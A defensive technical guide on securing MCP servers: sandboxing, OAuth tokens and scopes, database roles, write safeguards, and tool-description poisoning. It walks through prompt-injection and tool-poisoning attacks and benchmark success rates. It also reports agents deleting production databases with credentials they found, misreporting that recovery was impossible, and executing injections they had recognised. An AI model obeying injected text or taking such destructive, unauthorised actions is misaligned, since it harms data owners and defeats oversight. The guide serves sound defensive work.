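VS Code now offers a sandbox for MCP servers, although its ordinary extensions still run with the editor's full rights. VS Code's *MCP configuration reference* lists settings for the folders a server may write to, the files it may not read and the sites it may contact. No setting reopens part of a blocked folder for reading. Rules that grant access apply to only one server, but rules that deny access can cover every sandboxed server in the configuration file. VS Code also accepts a portable configuration format, which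 does not support sandboxing.

When the user turns on this sandbox, VS Code stops asking them to confirm that server's tool calls. That is reasonable for a server whose only effects are inside a confined folder. It would be risky for the shop's mail server, because the sandbox has to let that server contact the mail service, and a misled agent could then send customers' details without anyone approving the message.

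Microsoft released Wassette in 2025 as an open-source runtime for tools built as WebAssembly components. A tool cannot access files, environment variables or the network until somebody grants it permission. The developer has to supply the tool as a WebAssembly component, so the shop could not simply move its existing file server into Wassette.

### Interfaces supplied by servers

Servers can also supply code that runs inside the host. MCP Apps, an extension to the protocol, lets a server provide an interactive page, such as a chart or a returns form, which the host displays in the conversation. VS Code still labels its support for these pages experimental.

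The MCP Apps specification calls for hosts to put each page in a sandboxed frame, a browser feature that separates it from the rest of the application, so it cannot read the host's own page or stored data. To make a tool call or other request, the page sends a message to the host, which can check the request or ask the user. Figma separates its plug-ins' windows in much the same way.

The frame also limits network access. The server declares which sites its page needs, and the host tells the browser to block all others. If the server declares none, the page cannot contact outside sites. But the server's developer writes these declarations, so the host or the user still has to decide whether they are reasonable.

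A page supplied by the server runs in the host, so a container around the server does not confine it. If the shop disconnects its file server from the network but the server's page is allowed to contact the developer's website, data from the price lists could still leave through the page. The shop should apply the same address list to the server and the page, or turn off such pages for servers that do not need them.

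### Checking that the boundary holds

The shop can adapt Huang and colleagues' three runs. It should place a harmless marker file outside the permitted folders and write a small program that tries to read it. The program should succeed without the boundary and fail with it, while the real server's normal tasks continue to work. The first run matters because a broken test program would also make the boundary look perfect.

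The same program can test the other limits.

| What to check | Test | Result if the boundary holds |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Open the marker directly, and through a link in a permitted folder | Both attempts fail |
| Writing | Change a price list, then fill in a returns form | Only the returns form changes |
| Environment | List the names of all variables | The list has no keys for other services |
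| Other programs | Start a second program and repeat the tests from it | The second program meets the same limits |
| Network | Contact an unlisted site by name and by number, then a service on the laptop | No connection succeeds |
| Start-up | Remove the settings file, then disable the sandbox software | The server does not start, or starts with stricter limits |

The host has to start the test program exactly as it starts the server. In Claude Code, a command the user types usually runs outside the sandbox, even when the agent's commands run inside it. Claude Code also runs commands without a sandbox if a required component is missing, unless the user has set it to stop instead, so a successful launch doesn't prove that the program is confined.

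An empty reply is also weak evidence, because the server may have crashed or rejected the request for another reason. Huang and colleagues distinguish a reply showing that the operating system refused access from one that merely lacks the secret. If the reply is unclear, the shop can check the sandbox's log for a refusal.

The tests need repeating after an update to the host as well as to the server. Cowork's local servers lost the protection of the virtual machine when Anthropic changed its own product, and no change to the servers' code was needed. Misuse of a permitted service does not show up as refused connections, so the shop still needs to check the mail account's log.

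## Limiting a server's rights in databases and business systems

A sandbox has to let the shop's mail server reach the mail service, and it cannot contain the remote database server. If the database server's login can delete every table, a sandbox on the laptop does not protect them. The shop therefore has to limit the rights of the account or token that each server uses, and the outside system has to enforce those limits.

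### Trusting the agent with broad rights

The shop could avoid this work if it could give its servers broad rights and trust the model to use them properly. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests how models with such rights respond to prompt injection. Its test system, GrantBox, connects an agent to ten real MCP servers, with 122 tools in total, that manage cloud machines, databases, email, notes and files, among other things.

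1. A language model wrote 100 ordinary requests. On average, each needed about six tools from three servers.
2. It also wrote 50 harmful requests, such as stealing data, destroying it or disrupting cloud machines, and gave each a plausible reason.
3. For each ordinary request, the researchers picked five harmful ones at random and injected them into the agent's work, one per run. This produced 500 attacks for each model and way of working.
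4. They tested four models in two ways of working. In one, the model chose each tool after seeing the last result. In the other, it wrote a complete plan first.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, choosing step by step | Attacks that succeeded, planning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |

The average across all eight settings was 84.8%. Planning first helped three of the four models, probably because an injected request stood out against the plan. Models sometimes noticed that an action would cause irreversible damage and asked for confirmation, but when they planned first, attacks meant to destroy data still succeeded 73% to 93% of the time.

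Zhang and colleagues tested the models without any added defences, and newer models may do better. They also don't explain whether they counted an attack as successful once the agent attempted the harmful call or only once the call worked. They suggest that more capable models are easier to manipulate because they follow complex instructions better, but GPT-5 had the lowest attack success rate when it planned first, and four models are too few to settle this. The researchers did not compare broad rights with narrow ones, so their results don't show how much narrower rights would help. The results do give the shop good reason not to depend on the model's judgment alone.

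### Whose identity the server uses

A server can act in an outside system under the user's own account or under one shared by all users. A shared account needs enough rights for the most privileged user, so the server's own code has to stop other users from exceeding theirs. The outside system's log also records every action under the same name, so it can't show which user was behind a mistake.

When a server uses the user's own account, the outside system applies that user's permissions and records the user's name. Remote MCP servers can do this through OAuth, a widely used standard for granting one program limited access to another. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes the exchange summarized below.

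1. The client contacts the server without a token. The server refuses and identifies the authorization server, the system that issues its tokens.
2. The client opens a browser page, where the support worker logs in and approves the access.
3. The authorization server issues a token, and the client sends it with every later request.

The protocol makes authorization optional. A local server that takes its credentials from the environment may use one key for all users, even when the service behind it could distinguish between them.

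Even the user's own rights can be too broad for a server. Willison (2025), in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, describes a demonstration against the MCP server of Atlassian, a business-software company. An outsider submitted a support ticket containing a prompt injection. When an employee used an AI tool on the ticket, the injected instructions ran with the employee's rights. The server had identified the employee correctly, but this did not prevent the attack because the instructions came from the outsider.

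The shop can reduce this risk by giving the support worker's agent a separate account, with only the part of her access it needs to handle customer emails. She may need to see staff records or issue large refunds, but the agent doesn't. The shop can then also tell her actions from the agent's in the log.

When a remote server has many customers, its operator also has to keep their identities separate. Asana failed to do this in 2025. According to UpGuard (2025), the flaw seems to have been in Asana's server from its release on 1 May. Asana found the flaw on 4 June, took the server offline, and notified customers on 16 June. It found no sign of an attack.

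Asana's customers couldn't have repaired the flaw. Asana could have added a second barrier by having its database tie every row to one organisation, though whether that would have caught this flaw depends on where it lay. UpGuard reports that the exposure was limited to the projects, tasks and other items that the MCP users' permissions covered, so a customer that had connected an account with access to two projects probably had less data at risk than one that had connected an administrator's account.

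### Which scopes the token carries

A scope is a named portion of access, such as reading orders but not editing them. Under the current MCP rules, a server should specify which scopes a request needs, and the client should request only those. If the server doesn't specify any, the client requests every scope on the server's published list.

The Model Context Protocol's maintainers intend that list to contain only what basic use requires. If a careless developer puts everything on it, the client will request everything unless the user or the authorization server narrows the request. The maintainers count this among developers' common mistakes, along with catch-all scopes such as "full-access". They also warn that people may abandon a consent page that lists too much.

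The server can ask for more scopes when the agent first needs them. Suppose the shop's token only allows the agent to read orders, and a customer asks to change her delivery address. The database server refuses the change and names the missing scope. The client then asks the support worker to approve a new token that includes it. The worker can tell what the request is for because it appears when the scope is needed, as when an Android app asks for location access after the user opens a map.

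With this method, the client should add each new scope to those it already had, because otherwise the agent might lose access it still needs. Over several weeks, the token could therefore come to include every scope that any task has required. The shop can counter this by periodically disconnecting the server and starting again from the basic scopes.

Scopes are usually too coarse to replace other checks. A scope for editing orders normally covers every order, so the server or database still has to check whether a particular user may edit a particular order. The MCP security guide warns developers against treating a token's scopes as sufficient permission.

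### How long the token lasts

Anyone who copies a token from a log or a settings file can use it until it expires or somebody revokes it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived tokens to limit how long a stolen token works.

To save the user from logging in every hour, the authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the client exchanges for new access tokens. For clients that cannot protect a secret of their own, such as many desktop programs, the authorization server must replace the refresh token each time the client uses it. A stolen refresh token can be more useful to an attacker than a stolen access token, so the host must store it safely. A hostile server can still misuse a short-lived token while it is valid.

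In spring 2026, a broad, long-lived token led to the loss of the live production database of PocketOS, a software company. According to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026), a coding agent ran into a credential problem during a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used to test changes. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume contained the production database and its backups.

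Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of the deletion in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found a token on the user's machine that gave access to everything in the Railway account. Railway also offered tokens limited to a single workspace or project, and a project token could cover just one environment. A token for the staging environment alone would have prevented the deletion. Abdelwahab acknowledges that Railway's token creation page didn't make it clear which to choose, and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required.

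Abdelwahab recommends Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and lets the user choose which projects it can reach. A misled agent can still misuse a permitted tool, so he overstates when he says the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. PocketOS's agent had called Railway's API directly. The incident shows that limiting an MCP server's token isn't enough if the agent can find one with broader permissions elsewhere.

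### Tokens issued for another service

A service should accept only tokens that an authorization server issued for it. Suppose the shop's agent also uses an accounting service. If the accounting service accepted tokens meant for the database server, anyone who took over the database server could use the support worker's token to read the accounts.

MCP therefore requires a client to name the intended server whenever it requests a token. The server must check that each token was meant for it and reject all others. The June 2025 specification already required clients to name the server (Model Context Protocol, 2025). *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes the July 2026 revision as a broader tightening of the rules after failures of this kind. Clients must name the server even when the authorization server can't bind the token to it, so the protection still depends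 on the authorization server.

The rules also forbid token passthrough, in which an MCP server forwards the client's token to another service. To look up a parcel in a courier's system, the database server must use a separate token issued by the courier's authorization server. If it passed on the client's token instead, the courier's log might show the wrong program as the source of the request, and the courier might assume that the database server had already checked the token. A thief with a stolen token could also use the database server as a relay to get around controls such as limits on the number of requests.

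Even if a malicious server ignores these rules, any other service that checks tokens properly will reject a token bound to that server, which protects the shop.

### The confused deputy in proxy servers

Suppose a proxy server connects many agents' MCP clients to an outside service, such as the shop's accounting service. The proxy uses a single fixed ID with the accounting service, whichever client made the request. When the support worker first connects, she has to give the accounting service her consent. The service then stores a cookie in her browser so that she doesn't have to consent again.

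A hostile client can then register with the same proxy and trick the support worker into opening a link. The accounting service recognises the cookie and the proxy's ID, so it skips its consent page. The proxy completes the login and passes the resulting access to the hostile client. This makes the proxy a confused deputy, since she never approved that client.

To prevent this, the proxy must ask each user for consent on its own page before sending them to the accounting service. That page must name the client, list the scopes, and show the address that will receive the login result. The proxy must record approvals separately for each user and client, and refuse a client whose return address differs in any way from the one it registered. The shop can check this by connecting a second client of its own. If no new consent page appears, the shop should stop using the proxy.

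This attack relies on a method that lets clients register automatically. The July revision deprecated that method, but proxies that still support it remain exposed.

### Database roles, views and row rules

Scopes control access to the MCP server, but the server also needs a login for the database. A database role is an account with its own list of rights. Suppose the shop's database has 12 tables and 500,000 rows. One table holds 40,000 customers, another holds 120,000 orders (three per customer), and the other ten hold 340,000 rows of payments, staff records and other data. The agent is answering one customer's email about her parcel.

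| What the server's login allows | Tables it can read | Rows it can read | Rows it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator role | 12 | 500,000 | 500,000, and it can delete whole tables |
| Read-only role for the whole database | 12 | 500,000 | None |
| Read-only role for customers and orders | 2 | 160,000 | None |
| Read-only role for a restricted view | None directly, only the view | 2,000 | None |
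| Read-only role with row-level rules on customers and orders | 2 | 4 | None |

Replacing the administrator role with a read-only one prevents changes to the data, but an attacker who misleads the agent can still steal all 500,000 rows. Limiting the role to two tables protects the payments and staff records, but all 40,000 customers remain exposed.

A view is a stored query that the database presents as a table. The shop's view lists the 2,000 orders that have not yet arrived, with only the order number, name, address, status and courier. The role has no rights to the tables underneath. This arrangement hides old orders and unnecessary columns, such as dates of birth, but the agent can no longer answer a question about last year's purchase.

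Row-level rules add a condition to every query so that the role sees only one customer's rows. If a customer has three orders, the agent can read her record and those orders, four rows in total. An agent that handles 80 such customers in a day reads 320 rows, but text planted in one customer's email can expose only that customer's four, provided the host starts a new conversation for each case.

The customer number used by the database has to come from something other than the model, because injected text can cause the model to supply a different one. Letting the model write its own database commands creates a similar risk, because a command might change the setting the rule depends on. It is safer for the server to offer a few fixed queries and take the customer's identity from the shop's ticket system.

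Some logins also bypass row rules, including administrator logins in PostgreSQL, a widely used database system. A PostgreSQL view normally reads its tables with the rights of the view's owner, so a view created by an administrator can also expose rows that the rules should hide. The shop should therefore test the rules with the login that the MCP server uses. None of these limits restricts the company that hosts the database, which can reach all of it.

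#### The Supabase demonstration

In 2025, a team at General Analysis showed what happens when a database's row-level access rules don't apply to an agent's login. Pomerium, which sells access-control software, compares the three roles involved. The customer could only create a support ticket and add messages to it. The human support worker could read and answer tickets but couldn't access sensitive tables. But the developer's coding agent used a service role that could run any command on any table.

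When the developer asked the agent to show recent tickets, the agent also read the attacker's message. It then copied private data into the ticket, where the attacker could read it. Willison (2025) points out in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* that this one server combined private data, hostile text and a way to send data out.

The support worker's role would have stopped this attack because it had no rights to the private tables. A read-only role would have stopped the agent from writing to the ticket, but an agent with another way to send data, such as the shop's mail server, could still have leaked what it read.

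Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replies that no customer had reported such a leak and that the row rules had not failed. Supabase had added a read-only mode, a way to turn off groups of tools, and a mode that confines the server to one project. Without that last mode, Supabase explains, the server can reach every project in the organisation. Supabase also tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model not to follow commands in the results, which reduced the risk but did not remove it.

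Supabase concluded that developers should never connect agents directly to production data, and its documentation still restricts the server to development and testing. The shop can't fully follow that advice because its agent needs real orders to answer customers. But it can use a server with a few narrow queries instead of connecting a developer's general-purpose tool to those orders. Microsoft (2026) offers such a server, which exposes only the tables, views and fields that its configuration lists for each role. Microsoft's program applies those limits before a query reaches the database, so its database login should also have narrow rights.

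### Read-only settings in the server

A server can be set to read-only even though its database login allows changes. Anthropic published an example server for PostgreSQL that worked this way. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains why the read-only setting failed.

The server ran each of the model's queries in a read-only transaction. A transaction is a group of operations that the database treats as a unit, and PostgreSQL blocks any change inside a read-only one. But the server accepted several commands in a single call, so a caller could end the transaction with one command and change or delete data with another. The login's permissions allowed those changes.

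Anthropic released the server on 19 November 2024, and a researcher reported the flaw eight days later. Datadog found it independently and reported it with a fix in April 2025. On 29 May, Anthropic fixed the source code and retired the server, but the packages that people downloaded were not fixed. In August, the flawed npm package still had about 21,000 downloads a week.

A read-only database login would have protected the data whatever the server's code did. Datadog strongly recommends one but calls it a partial remedy, because different calls could share a database connection, and a caller could change that connection's settings so that other people's queries failed. The full fix also limits each call to one command and closes the connection afterwards.

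Amazon's cloud division (AWS) had a similar problem with its own PostgreSQL server, which checked queries against a list of forbidden commands. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) disclosed in September that the list was incomplete, so injected text could lead to changes in a supposedly read-only database. AWS calls a database role with minimal rights "the strongest control" and recommends keeping the server's own check as a second layer. A separate AWS bulletin (2026) describes another flaw in the same server that affected only databases where the login had administrator rights or permission to run programs.

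A read-only role can also let a server read too much. After a flaw was discovered in Postgres MCP Pro, a third server, Forkast advised users to choose a role that cannot read files on the database machine.

The shop can check whether the database itself blocks writes by logging in to a test copy with the MCP server's credentials, using an ordinary database program, and trying to change a row. If the change succeeds, only the server's code is keeping the agent read-only.

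### Safeguards on writes

The shop's agent has to change some data, such as delivery addresses, and these changes can go wrong even if nobody attacks the agent. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data-security software company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker.

#### Limits on each change

Ordinary permission to update the orders table would let the agent alter all 120,000 orders. The shop can instead give the server's role permission to run one stored procedure, a small program inside the database. The procedure takes an order number and a new address, rejects orders that have already left the warehouse, and changes one row. If it would change more than one, it cancels the whole transaction.

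The shop can also limit how often the agent uses the procedure. With a limit of 20 changes an hour, a misled agent could spoil at most 20 addresses an hour. Payments need limits on value as well. If the shop allows refunds of up to £30 each and £300 a day, it can lose at most £300 a day through refunds. The database or payment service should keep these totals, because a count kept in the agent's conversation disappears when a new conversation starts.

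#### Previews

A preview shows what a change will do before it takes effect. Railway, for example, collects proposed changes to a project so the user can review them together and discard any of them. The preview should come from the system that will make the change, because the model's description may be wrong. For an address change, the support worker needs to see the order number, the old address and the new one.

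Preparing a preview can itself cause damage. In July 2026, a developer reported that Claude Opus 5 had erased a production database at Supabase while repairing its structure. According to AI Incident Database's *Prisma*, the agent ran a command that compares two versions of a database using a disposable "shadow" database. The agent had given the command the address of the real database instead, so the command deleted all 22 tables.

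Prisma, the company that makes the tool, explains that the tool empties the shadow database at the start of every run without requesting confirmation. Its documentation warned users not to give the shadow database the same address as the main one. The command would have been stopped if the agent's login had lacked the right to delete tables, or if the agent had been given credentials only for a test database.

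#### Separate test systems

The Replit deletion of July 2025 had a similar cause. Jason Lemkin, who runs the business-software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his production database. SaaStr reports that he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to change the code. The preview version of his application shared a database with the live version, though he had assumed it had its own.

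According to Fortune (2025), Replit responded to the deletion by automatically separating development databases from production ones and adding a planning-only mode for the agent. Separation would have prevented this deletion if the agent had held credentials only for the development database. The written warnings did not limit what the agent could do, because its login still had the right to delete the data.

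The shop can test a new server or a new version of the agent on a separate database with invented customers. This reduces the risk from software changes but not the risk from each customer's email, because the agent still has to do its everyday work in the real database.

#### Reversible changes and backups

The stored procedure can save each old address in a history table that the agent's role cannot alter. The shop can then undo one bad change without restoring the whole database. The database can also mark a row as deleted and remove it later. Nobody can recall a sent email, so the mail service could hold the agent's messages for ten minutes to give the support worker a chance to stop them.

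An undo feature has to cover every way of deleting data. Before the PocketOS incident, Railway kept a volume for 48 hours if the user deleted it on the website, but removed it immediately if the user deleted it through the API. Railway has since added the delay to API deletions too.

Backups need protection from the agent's credentials. Prisma mentions another case in which an agent deleted a hosted database and its snapshots, the saved copies the owner might have used to restore it. At PocketOS, the deletion also made the customer's backups appear unavailable. Railway says it keeps separate offsite copies in case of disaster, and it recovered the database. The shop should store at least one copy under an account that neither the agent nor its servers can use.

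The agent is also unreliable about recovery. Replit's agent told Lemkin that restoring the database would not work, but he recovered the data himself. The shop should practise a restore on its test system before it needs one, and check how much recent work is missing. With a nightly backup, it could lose most of a day's orders if data is deleted late in the afternoon.

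## Preventing tool descriptions from steering the agent

The shop can limit its file server to two folders, disconnect it from the network and give it no passwords, but the model will still read whatever the server's developer wrote in the tool descriptions. The server sends these descriptions over the same channel as its ordinary replies, and a sandbox does not check what the text means.

### How a description affects other servers' tools

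The model needs descriptions to choose tools, and many legitimate descriptions contain instructions, such as to use a certain date format or to look up an order before changing it. A host therefore can't ban instructions from descriptions, and the model can't reliably distinguish useful instructions from an attacker's.

Hosts usually put the tool descriptions from all connected servers into one context. Suppose the file server's developer adds a rule about who should receive customer emails to the description of the returns-form tool. When the support worker asks the agent to answer a customer, the model reads this rule alongside the mail server's descriptions and may follow it when filling in the recipient. As with the AMZPRO plug-in, this can happen without the agent ever calling the file server. The mail server receives a valid call, and the file server's sandbox has nothing to block.

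### Three kinds of misleading description

Tool poisoning is deliberate, and the attacker usually hides the instructions from the user. When the instructions concern another server's tool, as in the example above, researchers call the attack tool shadowing.

A developer may also write a description to win business from rivals, as Expedia's ChatGPT plug-in did by saying it should be used for every travel question. Such a description may contain nothing secret or obviously hostile. Attackers can also refine their wording systematically. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) describes ToolHijacker, which treats writing misleading tool documentation as an optimisation problem. A related trick is to give a tool or server a name that imitates a trusted one.

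Other descriptions are wrong by mistake. A developer might write that a tool "updates the delivery address" when it changes the address on all of a customer's open orders. The agent would then cause damage while using the tool as documented. A search for hostile wording would miss this error, but a trial on a test database would probably reveal it.

### Invariant Labs' disclosure

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* introduced the term "tool poisoning" on 1 April 2025 and demonstrated two attacks on the coding agent Cursor. In the first, a malicious server offered a tool for adding numbers. Hidden text in the tool's description led the agent to read a settings file and a private login key, then pass both to the server in an extra argument. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog did not show the full arguments.

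In the second demonstration, Invariant Labs connected the agent to a trusted mail server as well as the malicious one. The agent sent every email to an address given in the malicious server's tool description, even though the user had named another recipient. In the log, only the arguments of the mail calls revealed the change. Invariant Labs sold security tools for agents, and its demonstrations showed that the attack could work but not how often it would.

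### MCPTox

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured attack success rates on a larger scale, using 45 real servers with 353 tools. The paper reports 1,348 test cases, although its breakdown by attack type adds up to 1,497.

1. The researchers gave the model a real server's list of tools and added one poisoned tool.
2. They sent the model an ordinary request, such as creating a file or sending an email.
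3. They recorded which tools the model called and with what arguments. The attack succeeded if the model used a legitimate tool for the harmful action.

The "20 agents" in the study are 16 models, four of them tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning. On average, 36.5% of attacks succeeded. The rate ranged from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b without reasoning to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini.

| Aim of the poisoned description | Average success |
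|---|---|
| When the user asks for the poisoned tool, make the agent misuse another tool | 36.7% |
| When the user asks for something else, add a harmful call | 26.7% |
| Change an argument in a call the user wanted | 46.7% |

Changed arguments are probably harder for a model to detect because the call itself matches the request. Models rarely detected any of the attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in fewer than 3% of cases.

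In 18.9% of the failed attacks, the model still tried to call the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues did not count this as a success because such a call would be less stealthy, but it could send data to the attacker's server.

More capable models were often more vulnerable, which Wang and colleagues attribute to these models being better at following instructions. Attacks on the four Qwen3 models succeeded about 15% of the time on average without reasoning and 44.5% with it.

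A model's resistance to injected text in tool results is weak evidence of its resistance to poisoned descriptions. Wang and colleagues moved attacks from an older test of tool results into tool descriptions. Against Qwen3-8b with reasoning, these attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for attacks written for descriptions.

### MCPSecBench

*MCPSECBENCH* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested three platforms with 17 kinds of attack, repeating each 15 times. Four of the 17 relied on misleading descriptions or names.

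| Attack | Claude Desktop with Opus 4.5 | OpenAI with GPT-4.1 | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Tool shadowing | 3 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Imitated tool name | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Imitated server name | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

The perfect scores show that particular attacks worked reliably. Repeating an attack reveals little about how the host would handle different wording, so the scores do not establish that every poisoned description would succeed on these platforms.

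### Whether newer models resist better

In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models in July 2026. They repeated the scenarios across 12 frameworks (software libraries for building agents), counting OpenAI's plain programming interface as one. Each agent had a malicious server and a legitimate one that could handle files and send web requests. The researchers planted a secret in a file and set up a separate web server to record anything the agent sent there.

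Attacks succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 valid runs, or 22.9%. Success could mean that the agent read the planted file, made a call containing the secret or the attacker's address, or contacted the recording server. The secret reached that server in 255 runs. In 1,067 others, the agent called a dummy tool that logged the request without sending anything, so those runs show only what the agent tried to do.

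| Model | Successful attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 of 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 of 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 of 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 of 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 of 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 of 527 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 of 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 of 493 | 49.7% |

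Resistance has improved greatly in some model families. Anthropic's three newest models had attack success rates below 2%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were above 12%. They also recognised attacks more often than the models in MCPTox. Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. But Mistral's newer large model had twice the attack success rate of its predecessor, so an organisation can't assume that the latest model is safer.

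Comparing these rates with MCPTox's would misrepresent progress. DeepSeek-R1 followed 70.9% of the attacks in MCPTox but 3.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's test, so the attacks and set-up can affect the rate more than the model's age does.

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares older models (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with newer ones (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) on tools registered through WebMCP. With the newer models, the average success rate fell from 74% to 59% for one attack based on a tool's description and from 35% to 17% for another, but stayed at 36% for a third. Attacks on the way tools are registered still worked almost every time.

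Even a rate of 0.4% offers limited reassurance against a determined attacker. When Shaikh and Montaruli repeated their whole test, 93.5% of the combinations gave the same result, so an attacker who finds wording that works on a particular model can expect it to keep working, at least until the model changes. The scenarios also came from published techniques, which may have been in newer models' training data, and nobody adapted them to a model that resisted.

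A model may also recognise an attack and carry it out anyway. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 described the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call.

### How common poisoned descriptions are

The widely repeated figure that 5.5% of MCP servers contain tool poisoning comes from a scan of only 83 randomly sampled servers, according to *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026). The figure was reported in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025), whose abstract gives it just after stating that 1,899 servers were evaluated.

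Even 83 may be too high, because no whole number of servers is 5.5% of 83. Four out of 73 would give 5.5%, so perhaps ten of the sampled servers produced no usable result. Given statistical uncertainty, the true rate could then be anywhere from about 2% to 13%, before considering false alarms.

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, found no overt tool poisoning in a scan of 14,353 servers from the official MCP registry. Kraishan calculates that the true rate is below 0.027%, or about four of these servers. But the scanner looked for poisoning in tool definitions, which it recovered from only 4,238 code repositories. Applying the same formula to that number raises the upper limit to about 0.09%. The scanner also couldn't detect disguised wording.

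Obvious poisoning therefore seems to be rare in the official registry, and the 5.5% figure is a poor guide to the whole ecosystem. Neither study provides much evidence about subtle persuasion, honest errors or descriptions that a remote operator changes later.

### Defences and their costs

The shop can't rely on the software between the server and the model to check descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli inspected the code of the frameworks they tested and found none that checked them. They reported the problem in five disclosures to four organisations, which rejected them all. LangChain replied that its library should pass on the information exactly as the server supplied it. Microsoft replied that its AutoGen documentation already treats MCP servers as trusted.

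#### Showing people the full text

Invariant Labs recommends that hosts show users the tool descriptions and mark which parts the model can see. This would make crude poisoning easier to find, and the agent would remain just as useful because its tools would stay the same.

Few users are likely to read the tool descriptions in full, since few Android users looked at permission lists before installing an app. The shop would do better to have one person read the full text before approving a server, and again whenever the host detects a change. That person should also see the argument descriptions and any characters that a screen normally hides. A careful reader might still accept a false but plausible statement about what a tool does.

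#### Filtering descriptions

A filter searches descriptions for suspicious wording and rejects the tool or alerts a reviewer. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple one that looks for command-like phrases, encoded text and unusual length. It caught 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%). In six of those nine, the flagged wording was only advice to use another tool from the same server. The filter missed attacks in other languages, attacks worded as policies, and attacks that arrived outside the description.

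Existing scanners have also missed many malicious servers. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested two scanners on 120 purpose-built malicious servers, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack. One, mcp-scan from Invariant Labs, detected only four servers, all with poisoned descriptions. Like SandScope, mcp-scan has to launch a server to test it, so the shop should run the scanner inside a sandbox.

More elaborate filters can detect more attacks, but they may interfere with ordinary work. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş review a system that combines signed descriptions, checks by a second model and simple rules. With all three switched on, it wrongly flagged 21.6% of harmless cases and reduced the share of tasks that agents completed from 93.5% to 78.4%. Another system, MindGuard, detected 91.2% of attacks with 0.9% false alarms by examining the model's internal attention patterns, which customers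 who use a model over the internet normally can't see.

A filter's reported false-alarm rate can be misleadingly low if it leaves out harmless texts that the filter sends to a person. In one configuration of CASCADE, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş's filter, the rate was 1.51% counting only the harmless texts it blocked, and 11.7% counting those it sent to a person as well.

Yang and colleagues added two existing defences, MCIP and FAN, to the three platforms they tested. MCIP stopped two of 15 tool poisoning attacks on OpenAI's platform and none on the others, while FAN stopped none on any platform. FAN reduced tool shadowing on all three platforms, but on OpenAI's platform MCIP increased the number of successful shadowing attacks from 8 in 15 to 13. MCIP also raised the average cost of a test round from $0.41 to $0.76 on Claude Desktop and from $0.11 to $0.46 on Cursor, while FAN added little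 cost.

#### Rewriting descriptions

The host can replace a developer's description with one that someone else has written. For a few tools, the shop could write the replacements by hand. A short description such as "fills in one returns form in the returns folder" gives the model only what it needs. The shop would also have to rewrite the argument descriptions, and repeat the work when a tool changes. If it leaves out a necessary detail, the agent may make more mistakes.

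*Weighing the Envelope* describes TRUSTDESC, which generates tool descriptions from a tool's code. This could remove planted instructions and correct honest errors. It might also have exposed the hidden copies in postmark-mcp, since the line that sent them was in the code. But the shop can't use it on its remote database server without the operator's code, and a malicious developer could put comments in the code to try to mislead the model that writes the descriptions.

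#### Separating tool names

If two servers both offer a tool called "search", the model or host could confuse the two tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* recommends that a host that combines several servers distinguish between such tools, for example by adding a server identifier to each name. The host should choose the identifier itself, because two servers can report the same server name.

Shaikh and Montaruli's results suggest that handling duplicate names can prevent some attacks. Pydantic AI refuses to register a tool whose name is already in use, which blocked the 14 scenarios that copied a legitimate name. The overall attack success rate was 16.6% for Pydantic AI and between 23.4% and 26.1% for nine other frameworks. Refusing duplicates can also block honest servers that happen to use the same tool name. Adding a prefix to tool names avoids that problem, but the researchers did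 not test prefixes. Neither measure blocks a rule about emails in the description of a uniquely named tool.

#### Training models to resist

Choosing a more resistant model made the largest difference in Shaikh and Montaruli's test. This requires no changes to servers and can protect against wording that a filter would miss. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how well the models completed the same tasks without an attack, so it is unclear whether more resistant models are less useful. A model that is too resistant might ignore legitimate advice in tool descriptions.

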